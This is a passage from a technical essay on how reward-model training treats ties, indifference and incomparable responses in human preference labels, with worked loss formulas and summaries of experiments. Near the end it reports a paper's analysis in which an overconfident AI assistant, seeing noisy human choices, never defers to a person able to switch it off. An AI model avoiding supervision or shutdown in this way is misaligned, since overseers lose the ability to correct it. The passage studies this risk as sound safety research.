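| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Span of 4, dropped |
| −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Response 2 slightly better |

A pair that passes the span rule can get a zero only if its annotators split over which response was "slightly better", because any other two opposing labels are at least three points apart. Yet Wang and colleagues, in their chart of the results, describe a zero as one response being "as good as" the other.

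The number of annotators also affects the result. Three annotators who split two to one get a label of zero, while five who split three to two get a slight preference, because the rule ignores the two dissenters. Someone reading only the final label would think the second group agreed more than the first.

This complicates one of Wang and colleagues' arguments for comparisons, which is that they can detect finer differences than scores can. Their evidence is that 45.5% of pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score still had an overall preference for one response. Suppose, though, that annotators who saw no difference picked at random between the two "slightly better" grades. The three labels kept would all match 25% of the time with three annotators, 62.5% with four and 100% with five. Some of the 45.5% could therefore be arbitrary choices that the selection rule made look consistent.

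The same caution applies to the reported agreement between annotators, because keeping the most similar labels would raise agreement even if those labels were no more accurate. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the zeros were removed.

Ties can also come from scores. In the original HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators rated each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues inferred which response an annotator preferred from the difference between that annotator's two scores. If an annotator gave both responses a 3, the pair counts as a tie, although nobody asked which response was better.

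In MultiPref, the other dataset in their study, each of four annotators could choose a response or report a tie, so four ties can be distinguished from a two-to-two split. This matters because opposed preferences can be strong. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Among the disagreements Zhang and colleagues examined, length played a part in 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, while factual or other errors played a part in 14% and 24%. A developer can learn from an even split over length that annotators have different tastes, which four ties would not show.

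### What arena draws contain

Chatbot Arena uses votes to rate whole models. Tang and colleagues describe how its online Bradley–Terry system handles a draw by applying a win and a loss at the same time. Suppose model $a$ has an expected chance $E$ of winning and the size of each update is $\eta$. The change in its rating is

$$\eta(1 - E) + \eta(0 - E) = 2\eta\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - E\right).$$

This is twice the change that a single half-and-half label would cause. If $E$ is 0.73, the draw lowers the favourite's rating by $0.46\eta$ and raises the other model's by the same amount. If the models have equal ratings, nothing changes. A draw counts as evidence that the two models are equally able, regardless of what the voter meant.

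Tang and colleagues tested this assumption by leaving out the updates for draws. They used four rating systems on three datasets, the largest containing 106,000 text conversations. Each system predicted every vote, including draws, before receiving it. Skipping the draw updates improved average accuracy, in relative terms, by 3.0% for the Elo system from chess, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, and 0.7% and 0.5% for the other two. On one dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference.

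The gains are small outside Elo, but they support the earlier finding that draws are poor evidence of equal ability.

In the same study, draws were more common on the most objective questions and less common on the most subjective ones. This suggests that many arena draws record similar answers rather than hard choices, because if most draws came from people who couldn't weigh competing values, we might expect more of them on subjective questions. The evidence is indirect because GPT-4.1 rated how subjective each question was, and a subjective question can still be easy for someone with firm tastes. Arena visitors also write their own prompts and know what they want, whereas a paid annotator may have to guess.

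Tang and colleagues analysed wins, losses and draws, with no separate category for "both are bad", so such votes either count as draws or are missing. A visitor who rejected two wrong answers could therefore have the same record as one who liked two right answers.

### Reasons missing from the record

A developer can recover some of the lost distinctions if the original answers still exist. Individual votes show whether people called the pair a tie or disagreed about which response was better, and the button each person pressed shows whether they chose "tie" or "both are bad". A label of one half for each response records neither. Discarding a comparison loses even more, because later users of the dataset can't see that anyone had trouble with that pair.

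Even complete records rarely show why a person named no winner. Careless ties are hard to detect, and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes the same problem on open platforms, where visitors have no incentive to vote carefully. It suggests asking for written reasons, which may also discourage careless voting. HelpSteer2-Preference collected reasons why one response was better, but it had no tie option, so those reasons don't explain why an annotator might have wanted to call the responses equal.

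Repeating a comparison would at least show whether an answer is stable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that widely used preference datasets seldom include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person. They therefore studied two datasets with repeated or very similar items. Both contain ratings out of 100 rather than comparisons, so the results are only indirect evidence about ties.

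### Annotators who contradict themselves

The first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. The share there was 36%, though the prompts in each pair were less alike and some differed in how harmful they should seem.

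They then sorted 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give without having an opinion. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. One person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

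A person who constructs preferences in this way resembles our indecisive annotator. If she thinks about candour one day and kindness the next, she will prefer A on the first day and B on the second, and may report a tie when she thinks about both. But indifference could also make her answers vary, and the two categories don't correspond exactly to indifference and indecisiveness.

All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. Ghafouri and colleagues also separated the two categories largely by content. They treated variation on a routine greeting as a non-attitude and variation on a contested question as a constructed preference, so part of the pattern follows from their definitions.

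Inattention may also explain inconsistent ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and content of the prompt. In PluriHarms, 17% of ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

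Removing inconsistent annotators can change the result as well as its reliability. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively. The rating scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

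Filtering annotators for consistency could also remove those who cannot rank some of the responses. In the headset experiments, the most indecisive third of participants were much less consistent when they had to choose than when they could decline. If a developer forces annotators to choose and then keeps only the consistent ones, the remaining labels may fit a complete ranking well partly because the annotators who could not rank the responses were removed.

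## Training experiments that treat a tie as equal reward

A developer who has tie labels must decide how to treat them in the loss. Let $d = r_i - r_j$ be the difference between the rewards of two responses. Three of the four treatments below push $d$ towards zero. The other drops the pair, so the tie label does not affect $d$.

### Four treatments of a tie

A dropped pair adds nothing to the loss. Developers also drop weak preferences. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, merged the two strongest and discarded the rest.

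A half-and-half soft label applies the Bradley–Terry loss once in each direction, with half the weight each time:

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)=\log\!\left(2\cosh\tfrac{d}{2}\right).$$

This is smallest at $d=0$, where it equals about 0.69. A Bradley–Terry model trained this way still never predicts a tie.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper gave ties a probability of their own in 1967. Their model has a parameter $\theta \ge 1$:

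$$P(i\text{ wins})=\sigma(d-\log\theta),\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\theta^2-1}{(1+\theta e^{d})(1+\theta e^{-d})}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ sets a noisy threshold, so a response needs a lead of $\log\theta$ to have an even chance of winning outright. When $\theta=1$, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970, with a parameter $\nu \ge 0$:

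$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{d/2}}{\nu+2\cosh(d/2)},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{\nu+2\cosh(d/2)}.$$

Here the odds of $i$ winning rather than losing are $e^d$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, however common ties are.

The slope of each loss shows how strongly training on a tie label moves two unequal rewards closer together. The table uses $\theta=2$ and $\nu=1$, so both tie models give two responses with equal rewards a one-in-three chance of a tie.

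| Treatment | Loss for a tie | Slope at $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 |
| Half-and-half label | $\log(2\cosh(d/2))$ | 0.38 |
| Rao–Kupper | $-\log P(\text{tie})$ | 0.72 |
| Davidson | $-\log P(\text{tie})$ | 0.29 |

The Rao–Kupper slope is the modeled probability that $i$ wins minus the modeled probability that $j$ wins, and the Davidson slope is half that difference. Both slopes are zero only when the rewards are equal. If annotators keep reporting no preference between two responses, fitting either model gives the responses similar rewards, because neither model has a separate outcome for pairs that people cannot compare.

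### What three labels teach a reward model

The indecisive annotator labels A+ as strictly better than A and gives the other two pairs half-and-half labels. No set of rewards fits all three labels exactly, but training still finds the rewards that fit them best overall.

If we fix B's reward at 0, the symmetry of the labels puts A+ at $x$ and A at $-x$ for some $x$. The total loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-2x})+2\log\!\left(2\cosh\tfrac{x}{2}\right),$$

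and its derivative is zero when $\tanh(x/2)=2/(1+e^{2x})$. Writing $t=e^x$ turns this into $t^3-t^2-t-3=0$. The only positive solution is $t\approx 2.13$, which gives $x\approx 0.76$. The gap between A+ and A is therefore about 1.51, with B exactly halfway. This is where the 68% predictions for B over A and for A+ over B come from, although nobody gave either ranking.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of candour and kindness, with weights $w_c$ and $w_k$, makes the consequences easier to see. A+ has one more point of each quality than A, so $w_c+w_k\approx 1.51$. A has two more points of candour than B and two fewer of kindness, so $2(w_c-w_k)\approx -0.76$. The weights are therefore about 0.57 for candour and 0.95 for kindness. This makes a point of kindness worth 1.67 points of candour, although the annotator never stated an exchange rate and doesn't have one.

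That rate depends on which comparisons the developer happened to ask for. Suppose the third response had been B+ = (2, 4) instead of A+. The same annotator prefers B+ to B and cannot rank either against A. The calculation is then the same with the two qualities swapped, so a point of *candour* is worth 1.67 points of kindness. Asking for both sets of comparisons would make the two qualities worth the same.

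Further training would use whichever rate resulted. With the original weights, a response scoring (0, 6), which is very warm but has no candour, has an 82% chance of beating A+, although the annotator cannot rank those two responses either.

Dropping the two ties removes this invented rate but does not preserve the gap. If each response has its own free reward, the remaining data do not determine B's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum, the form of the model and its starting weights, rather than the labels, determine how B compares with A and A+. The single strict label only pushes $w_c+w_k$ up, and gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally, so the reward model ends up adding up points. It then scores A and B the same and predicts A+ over B as confidently as A+ over A.

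The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can fit these three labels better if training also adjusts $\theta$ or $\nu$. In the Rao–Kupper model, placing $\log\theta$ between $x$ and $2x$ and scaling $x$ and $\log\theta$ up together makes all three labels as probable as we like. The model then acts as the threshold annotator, with B between A and A+. If the data also include the annotator's answers about B+, no value of $\theta$ works, because no threshold fits those answers.

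### What forced choices do to reward gaps

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked what happens if people really do follow the Rao–Kupper model but an interface makes them pick a winner. They assumed that people who would have reported a tie pick at random. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited data of this kind learns a difference of

$$\hat d = d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}}$$

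when the true difference is $d$. The extra term always has the opposite sign to $d$, so the learned gaps are too small. With $\theta=5$, a true gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.30. The order of the responses does not change, and the error never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is about 0.96 here.

Under these assumptions, half-and-half labels produce the same bias as coin tosses. Half credit for each response has the same average as a coin toss, so both lead to the same fitted gap. Half-and-half labels remove only the randomness of the toss. The Rao–Kupper loss also removes the bias, but only if people's ties arise the way the model assumes.

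In a simulation with known rewards, Liu, Ge and Zhu trained one network with each loss. The Bradley–Terry network's average error in reward gaps exceeded the other network's by 0.021 when $\theta$ was 2 and by 0.035 when $\theta$ was 10. The Rao–Kupper model generated the ties, so none could reflect incomparable options.

Their other experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats

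$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. Any loss written in terms of $d$ can use this implicit reward.

One experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has a winner for every pair, and corrected for the predicted shrinkage in the loss. The test accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best value of $\theta$. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way was also compared with one trained with ordinary DPO, and it won 55.8% of decided comparisons when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7% when Qwen2 was. These results support the idea that forced choices hide ties, but the training data contained no tie labels.

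To get tied pairs, Liu, Ge and Zhu asked the same two language models whether the responses in each pair were "equally good", allowing only "yes" or "no". Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as equal and Qwen 3,553. The win rate of the Rao–Kupper version over ordinary DPO rose with the share of ties in the training data and was clearly above 50% when the data contained only ties. With Llama as labeller and Qwen as judge, the win rate was above 50% whenever ties made up more than a fifth of the data. It was somewhat lower when the two models swapped roles.

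Asking whether two responses are "equally good" suits the method better than offering a general "no preference" button, because a labeller who could not rank them should answer "no", which would keep an incomparable pair out of the ties. But nobody checked whether the language models made this distinction, and pairs that received a "no" kept the winner from the original dataset. Liu, Ge and Zhu name the lack of human-labelled ties as their main limitation.

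### Equal scores and human ties in TODO

Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, also put the Rao–Kupper model into DPO. With $\alpha = \log\theta$, the loss for a strict label is $-\log\sigma(d-\alpha)$, which trains the model to reward the winner more than the loser by a margin. A tie label causes no update if the two rewards are already equal, whereas ordinary DPO, given the same pair with an arbitrary winner, would keep pushing the rewards apart.

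Guo and colleagues' main source of ties is UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt. Two responses count as tied if they have the same weighted score for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they express confidence. By this rule, 17% of the dataset's 383,000 pairs are ties. The researchers built training sets of 20,000 pairs with different shares of ties and set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The table gives average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

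| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.24 | 71.02 | 70.75 | 71.03 |
| 10% | 70.58 | 71.06 | 70.68 | 70.86 |
| 20% | 70.78 | 71.17 | 70.42 | 70.98 |
| 30% | 65.57 | 67.37 | 70.52 | 71.13 |

TODO beats DPO in every row, but including ties in the training data adds little to its scores. Compared with no ties, the best share of ties raises TODO's average by only 0.15 points for Mistral and 0.10 for Llama, and a 30% share lowers Mistral's average by more than three points. TODO's largest advantage over DPO, 4.8 points, appears when the data has no ties. That advantage must come from the margin on strict labels, and perhaps also from a poor DPO run, since the model scored lower after DPO than the 69.33 it had before preference training.

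Results were also mixed on MT Bench, where GPT-4 Turbo graded open-ended conversations out of 10. With TODO, Llama's score rose from 6.74 with no ties to 6.91 with 20% ties, while Mistral's fell steadily from 6.74 to 6.24 as the share of ties rose to 30%.

Some UltraFeedback ties could well be incomparable pairs. A weighted score adds up separate qualities, so two answers get the same total if one is more honest and the other is more helpful by an offsetting amount. Someone with no fixed exchange rate between honesty and helpfulness might be unable to rank them, but the weighted score treats them as equal. The separate scores would show which ties are of this kind.

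Guo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on votes from Chatbot Arena, so theirs is the clearest test that uses ties reported by people. Visitors labeled 29.4% of the pairs in the source dataset as ties. In one tied pair, both answers give the correct height of Mount Everest, but one adds a paragraph about the mountain's location and name. The visitor may have found the extra detail unimportant, or may have been unable to decide whether it was worth the extra length.

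With 17% ties in the training data, TODO's accuracy on the arena test set rose from 76.80% to 78.47%, while DPO's fell from 77.47% to 76.33%. TODO's MT Bench score also rose, from 5.52 to 5.83. These results use $\alpha=0.1$, and the benefit of ties depends on the value of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with 17% ties | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76.80% | 78.47% | +1.67 |
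| 0.2 | 77.00% | 77.93% | +0.93 |
| 0.5 | 77.53% | 77.87% | +0.34 |
| 0.8 | 77.27% | 76.40% | −0.87 |

The UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs, so an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. A gain of one or two points in a single run is encouraging but not decisive. Guo and colleagues suggest that other tie models, including Davidson's, could be used in the same way, but did not test any.

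### Half credit as an estimate of public opinion

Liu, Pan and colleagues defend the half-and-half label on different grounds. They read a label $Z$ between 0 and 1 as a noisy estimate of the share of people who prefer the first response, and train with

$$-Z\log\sigma(d)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-d).$$

They assume only that the label $Z$ equals, on average, the share of people who would prefer the response. "Same as" becomes 0.5, and on a five-level scale "slightly better" becomes 0.75. They recommend telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

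Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. Forced choices give $Z=1$ with probability 0.8 and $Z=0$ otherwise, so their variance is 0.16. If annotators instead give $Z=1$ with probability 0.6 and a tie, $Z=0.5$, with probability 0.4, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. The expected loss is the same for both kinds of label, so ties help by reducing noise when data are limited. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a general version of this result using a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

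They then trained reward models on binary, three-level, five-level and "oracle" labels. An oracle label is the exact share of people who prefer a response. Finer labels gave higher accuracy, both on data similar to the training set and on data from other sources. In a second experiment with a fixed number of training pairs, replacing some strict pairs with ties also helped. Individual annotators don't know the exact share of people who prefer a response, so at least the oracle labels cannot be annotators' own answers.

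The assumption does not protect against incomparability. Suppose half of the population cares only about candour and half only about kindness. Everyone prefers A+ to A, but people split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. Labels of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 match these preferences exactly. These are also the labels in the worked example, so even with perfect labels, the best Bradley–Terry fit favours A+ over B. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that standard reward models fail to account for disagreement between annotators.

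### Ties from labellers who see no difference

Like a threshold model, *When Labelers Stay Silent* (2026) treats a tie as a difference too small for the labeller to detect. Many pairs in standard benchmarks differ this little, and forcing a choice on them adds noise. Its method lets the labeller "stay silent", sorts the resulting ties into pairs where both responses are good and pairs where both are bad, and uses this information in training.

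Small models that could declare ties reportedly provided better supervision than large models or human experts who had to pick a winner. If this holds up, a developer would gain more from adding a tie option than from hiring better labellers. The method can also find ties in existing datasets without new labels.

Separating good pairs from bad ones restores a distinction that a plain tie label loses, but it does not separate equal pairs from incomparable ones. Two excellent responses with opposite strengths would both count as good, and a labeller who cannot rank them may report no preference for a reason unrelated to how small a difference they can detect.

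### Ties that developers build on purpose

Researchers can also construct a tie by changing something that should not matter. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to stop models from relying on spurious features, such as length or agreement with the user, that correlate with quality in the training data but do not make a response better.

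They show that DPO learns to reward these features when preferred responses have more of them on average or when the features are correlated with something that does matter. More data of the same kind does not help, because the correlation is part of the data. In one experiment with a small neural network, accuracy stayed at about 25% on a test that reversed the correlation, even as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

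Tie training adds pairs that are equally good but differ in spurious features, and picks the winner at random. On average this is the half-and-half loss. If $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in spurious features and $m$ the difference in implicit reward, the gradient is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)\Delta\phi_s.$$

When two tied responses differ only in spurious features, training on them shrinks the weights on those features until the model gives both responses the same reward. The developer does not need to know which features are spurious, as long as the tied pairs differ in them.

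In the main language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. During training, irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with quality.

| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict labels only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
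| 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The 23-point gain under the reversed correlation, with no loss on ordinary data, is far larger than any gain in the experiments with naturally occurring ties. The extra data from the ties does not seem to explain it, since extra strict labels had not helped the neural network and the two kinds of ties had different effects despite being equally numerous. Near-ties also worked, so exact equality was unnecessary.

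Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, asked which ties are worth including. Under the formula above, a tie has no effect on training if the model already gives both responses the same reward, so they chose the ties where the model's rewards differed most. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% on a version of the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On a second task, in which the safer response usually had more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

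The options in these ties are the least likely to be incomparable. In the hotel task, the researchers replaced seven irrelevant fields in the winning hotel's profile. In the emoji task, they removed every emoji from the safe response. The two versions in each task should be equally good by design, except in the emoji task if someone cares about emojis.

The method's strength would become a weakness if a developer treated our annotator's no-preference labels as ties of this kind. A and B differ in candour and kindness, so the gradient would act on qualities the annotator cares about. If each of the two no-preference pairs appeared ten times for every strict label, the fitted chance of A+ beating A would fall from 82% to 58%, even though she always prefers A+.

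Selecting ties by reward difference could make this more likely. Human no-preference labels may include incomparable pairs, and the rule cannot distinguish a large difference caused by a spurious feature from one caused by a quality that matters. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties outside controlled tasks.

### Why equal reward is a reasonable default

The results give developers good reasons to treat ties as equal reward in training. Picking an arbitrary winner adds noise, and the experiments with DPO suggest that models learn from that noise. The half-and-half label needs no new loss function, and developers can get the same average effect in existing software by listing the pair once in each order. The Rao–Kupper version adds one parameter.

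Many tied responses are probably close to equal in quality. Arena draws are more common on easy and objective questions, where both answers are often right. If most tie labels come from small differences, treating the responses as equal will usually be roughly correct. Training that treats near-ties as ties has also succeeded, which suggests that small errors do little harm.

There is also a case for equal rewards when two responses, A and B, are truly incomparable. A reward model has to give each response a number. If the numbers are equal, a language model that could produce only A or B would have no incentive to prefer either, and the annotator could not object to that. Equal rewards become a problem when a third response such as A+ is also compared, and the size of the problem depends on how often that happens.

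### What the experiments have not compared

The sources of the ties differ more than the loss functions do.

| Experiment | What made a pair a tie | Could it be incomparable? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Ge and Zhu | A language model called the responses "equally good" | Possibly, if the model answered carelessly |
| Guo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Equal weighted scores from GPT-4 | Yes, if strengths offset each other |
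| Guo and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | A visitor reported a tie | Yes |
| Liu, Pan and colleagues | A label of 0.5 | Yes, if the population is evenly split |
| *When Labelers Stay Silent* | The labeller could not tell which was better | Not as defined, but silence would look the same |
| Moya, Semendinger and colleagues and Moya, Matlia and colleagues | Researchers changed only irrelevant features | No, if those features really are irrelevant |

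None of these designs labels equal and incomparable pairs separately, so none can show whether equal reward works as well for incomparable pairs as for equal ones. An overall gain could come entirely from near-equal pairs and hide a loss on incomparable ones.

The usual measures would not reveal such a loss. Guo and colleagues tested accuracy on pairs with a clear winner. Other experiments used exam questions, win rates judged by language models, or tasks where the right answer was known in advance. A reward model could do well on all of these and still score A+ above B when people have no such preference.

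Another gap is that Guo and colleagues compared the Rao–Kupper loss mainly with methods that named a winner for each tied pair. They also trained on sets without ties, but replaced the ties with more strict pairs to keep the total at 20,000, which is not an option for a developer who has already paid for the tie labels. A direct comparison would use one set of human labels and vary only how the ties are treated, by dropping them, labeling them half and half, or applying one of the tie models. The models they trained were also small, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters.

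Forced-choice data cannot fill these gaps afterwards. An even split between two responses could come from two groups with opposite tastes, from people who answer at random, or from people who would have reported no preference if the interface had let them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, by Saravanan, Salla and Kota, proves that anonymous binary choices identify the overall direction of preference, but in an even split that direction is neutral under all three explanations, so it does not show which one is correct.

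A more informative experiment would compare a trained reward model's predictions with annotators' judgments of improved responses. If the model gives responses A and B equal rewards, and gives the improved versions A+ and B+ higher rewards than the originals, it must predict that A+ beats B and that B+ beats A. If the annotators who called A and B a tie still report no preference in either comparison, the model has learned two preferences that they do not have.

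## Mathematical models that learn from incomparable pairs

A reward model that gives each response one number cannot represent an annotator who prefers A+ to A but can't rank either against B. Some researchers have built models that give each response several numbers instead, one for each quality the annotator cares about. These models can treat "I can't compare these" as evidence that the qualities conflict.

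### Forced choices that look like noise

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon, works out what happens if such an annotator has to name a winner. She has two utilities and no fixed way to trade them off. Each time she must choose, she gives some weight $w$ to the first utility and $1-w$ to the second. If response $x$ leads response $y$ by $\Delta_1$ on the first utility and by $\Delta_2$ on the second, she picks $x$ when

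$$w\Delta_1+(1-w)\Delta_2>0.$$

The weight varies from one choice to the next around an average $t$. The authors assume that it follows a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and that a parameter $s$ controls how closely the weight stays near $t$. When $s$ is large,

$$P(x\text{ over }y)\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{s}}.$$

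Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 50% and 2 to about 98%. The formula has the same form as a standard model of a person who has one utility and makes random errors. The single utility is the weighted average of the two real ones, and the size of the errors depends on how much the two leads differ.

Suppose the annotator gives candour and kindness equal weight on average and $s=16$, so $\tau=1/8$.

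| Comparison | Lead in candour | Lead in kindness | Average lead | Size of the noise | Chance of picking the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| A+ over B | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 98% |
| A pair with a sharper conflict | 6 | −4 | 1 | 1.25 | 79% |
| A over B | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

The first three pairs have the same average lead, but the annotator's choices become less predictable as the conflict grows. She always picks a response that is better on both qualities, whatever weight she uses, so the unpredictability doesn't come from mistakes.

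A Bradley–Terry model cannot fit these choices exactly. It must give A and B equal rewards because each wins half the time, so it predicts that A+ beats both equally often. A developer who repeated the comparisons many times could detect the difference between 100% and 98%, but a dataset with one label per pair would not show it.

The small-improvement test also fails to distinguish indecisiveness from indifference in these forced choices. The annotator picks A+ over B 98% of the time, and by symmetry she picks B+ over A just as often. We would expect the same pattern from someone who thought A and B were equally good. Even if every weight between 0 and 1 were equally likely, she would pick the improved response 75% of the time in both comparisons.

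This result depends on the annotator having an average weight. Someone who leans towards equal weights when forced to choose already has a rough exchange rate between candour and kindness, even though she would decline to rank A and B if allowed. The authors note that other ways of settling forced choices can also make a consistent person look noisy.

They are mainly interested in what an AI assistant would conclude from such choices. In their game, the assistant can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the assistant is certain about the person's utility and her choices look noisy, deferring is never its best option, because she might reject a good action by mistake. Forcing a rational person to rank incomparable options can make her choices look noisy, which gives an overconfident assistant a reason to avoid her supervision. When the person can report incomparability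 and the assistant compares actions on both utilities, neither acting nor doing nothing is ever better on both than deferring to a rational person.

In 1,000 simulations with ordinary noise and one utility, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while assistants that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. So the problem comes from combining forced choices with overconfidence, and better uncertainty estimates would reduce it even with the same interface.

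### Learning utilities from sets of acceptable options

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also show how to learn two utilities when a person can mark several options as acceptable. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, that initially gives more probability to functions that assign similar utilities to similar options. Updating this distribution with the person's choices gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for each option's utility.

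Their simulated person accepts an option if it is the best on at least one utility. In one menu, the options have utilities of (7.25, 1.79) and (9.47, 3.05), and she accepts only the second. In another, they have utilities of (9.1, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), and she accepts both. The learning method looks for pairs of utility functions that meet two conditions on every menu:

- No accepted option beats another accepted option on both utilities.
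- No rejected option beats all the accepted ones on either utility.

The method recovered both curves from 100 simulated choices among 60 options, up to increasing transformations that leave every choice unchanged. The simulated person followed the rule the method assumes, so the result shows that the method can work under favourable conditions but doesn't show that people choose this way.

Accepting only the options that score highest on at least one utility is stricter than accepting every undominated option. If three responses score (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2), none dominates another, but the stricter rule rejects the third because it isn't the best on either utility. The two rules agree on any pair of options with no tied scores, so labels on such pairs can't show which rule an annotator follows.

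This approach grew out of earlier work on learning from sets of choices. In 2020, Karlson Pfannschmidt and Eyke Hüllermeier used a neural network to place options in a space where the chosen ones are undominated. *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation* (2021) replaced the network with one Gaussian process per utility and used the model to decide which options to try next. Although the method used only choices, it converged to the same results as a comparison method that was given the true utilities. In *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023), Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga added a way to estimate how many utilities a person has and reported better results than existing methods in simulations.

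In its basic form, the method assumes that no two options have the same utility, so it treats A and B as incomparable if a person accepts both. It therefore misclassifies a person who finds the responses equally good as indecisive, which is the opposite of the error that results from a half-and-half label. A developer who wants to avoid both errors needs separate labels for indifference and indecisiveness.

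### A model with four labels

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model with separate labels for indifference and indecisiveness. A person compares two trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and reports that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are indifferent between the two, or that the two are incomparable. For a chatbot, we can think of each trajectory as a response. The paper takes the distinction between indifference and incomparability from Eliaz and Ok.

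The model gives each response $d$ utilities, one for each objective. Let $\delta_i$ be the first response's lead on objective $i$. Drago and colleagues require any reasonable model to behave as follows in extreme cases:

- If the first response leads by the same, ever larger amount on every objective, "first is better" becomes the most probable label. The same holds for the second response.
- If the responses are equal on every objective, "indifferent" is the most probable label.
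- If the first response leads on some objectives and trails on the others by ever larger amounts, "incomparable" becomes the most probable label.

Their multi-objective Bradley–Terry model meets these requirements by giving each label a score:

$$h_{\text{first}}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad h_{\text{second}}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,$$

$$h_{\text{indifferent}}=\alpha,\qquad h_{\text{incomparable}}=\gamma\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta.$$

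Here $\bar\delta$ is the average lead. The square root measures how much the leads differ, so it is zero when they are all equal and large when the objectives conflict. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how readily the person reports indifference and incomparability, and $\gamma$ controls how sensitive she is to conflict. The probability of a label is $e^{h}$ for that label divided by the sum of $e^{h}$ over all four labels.

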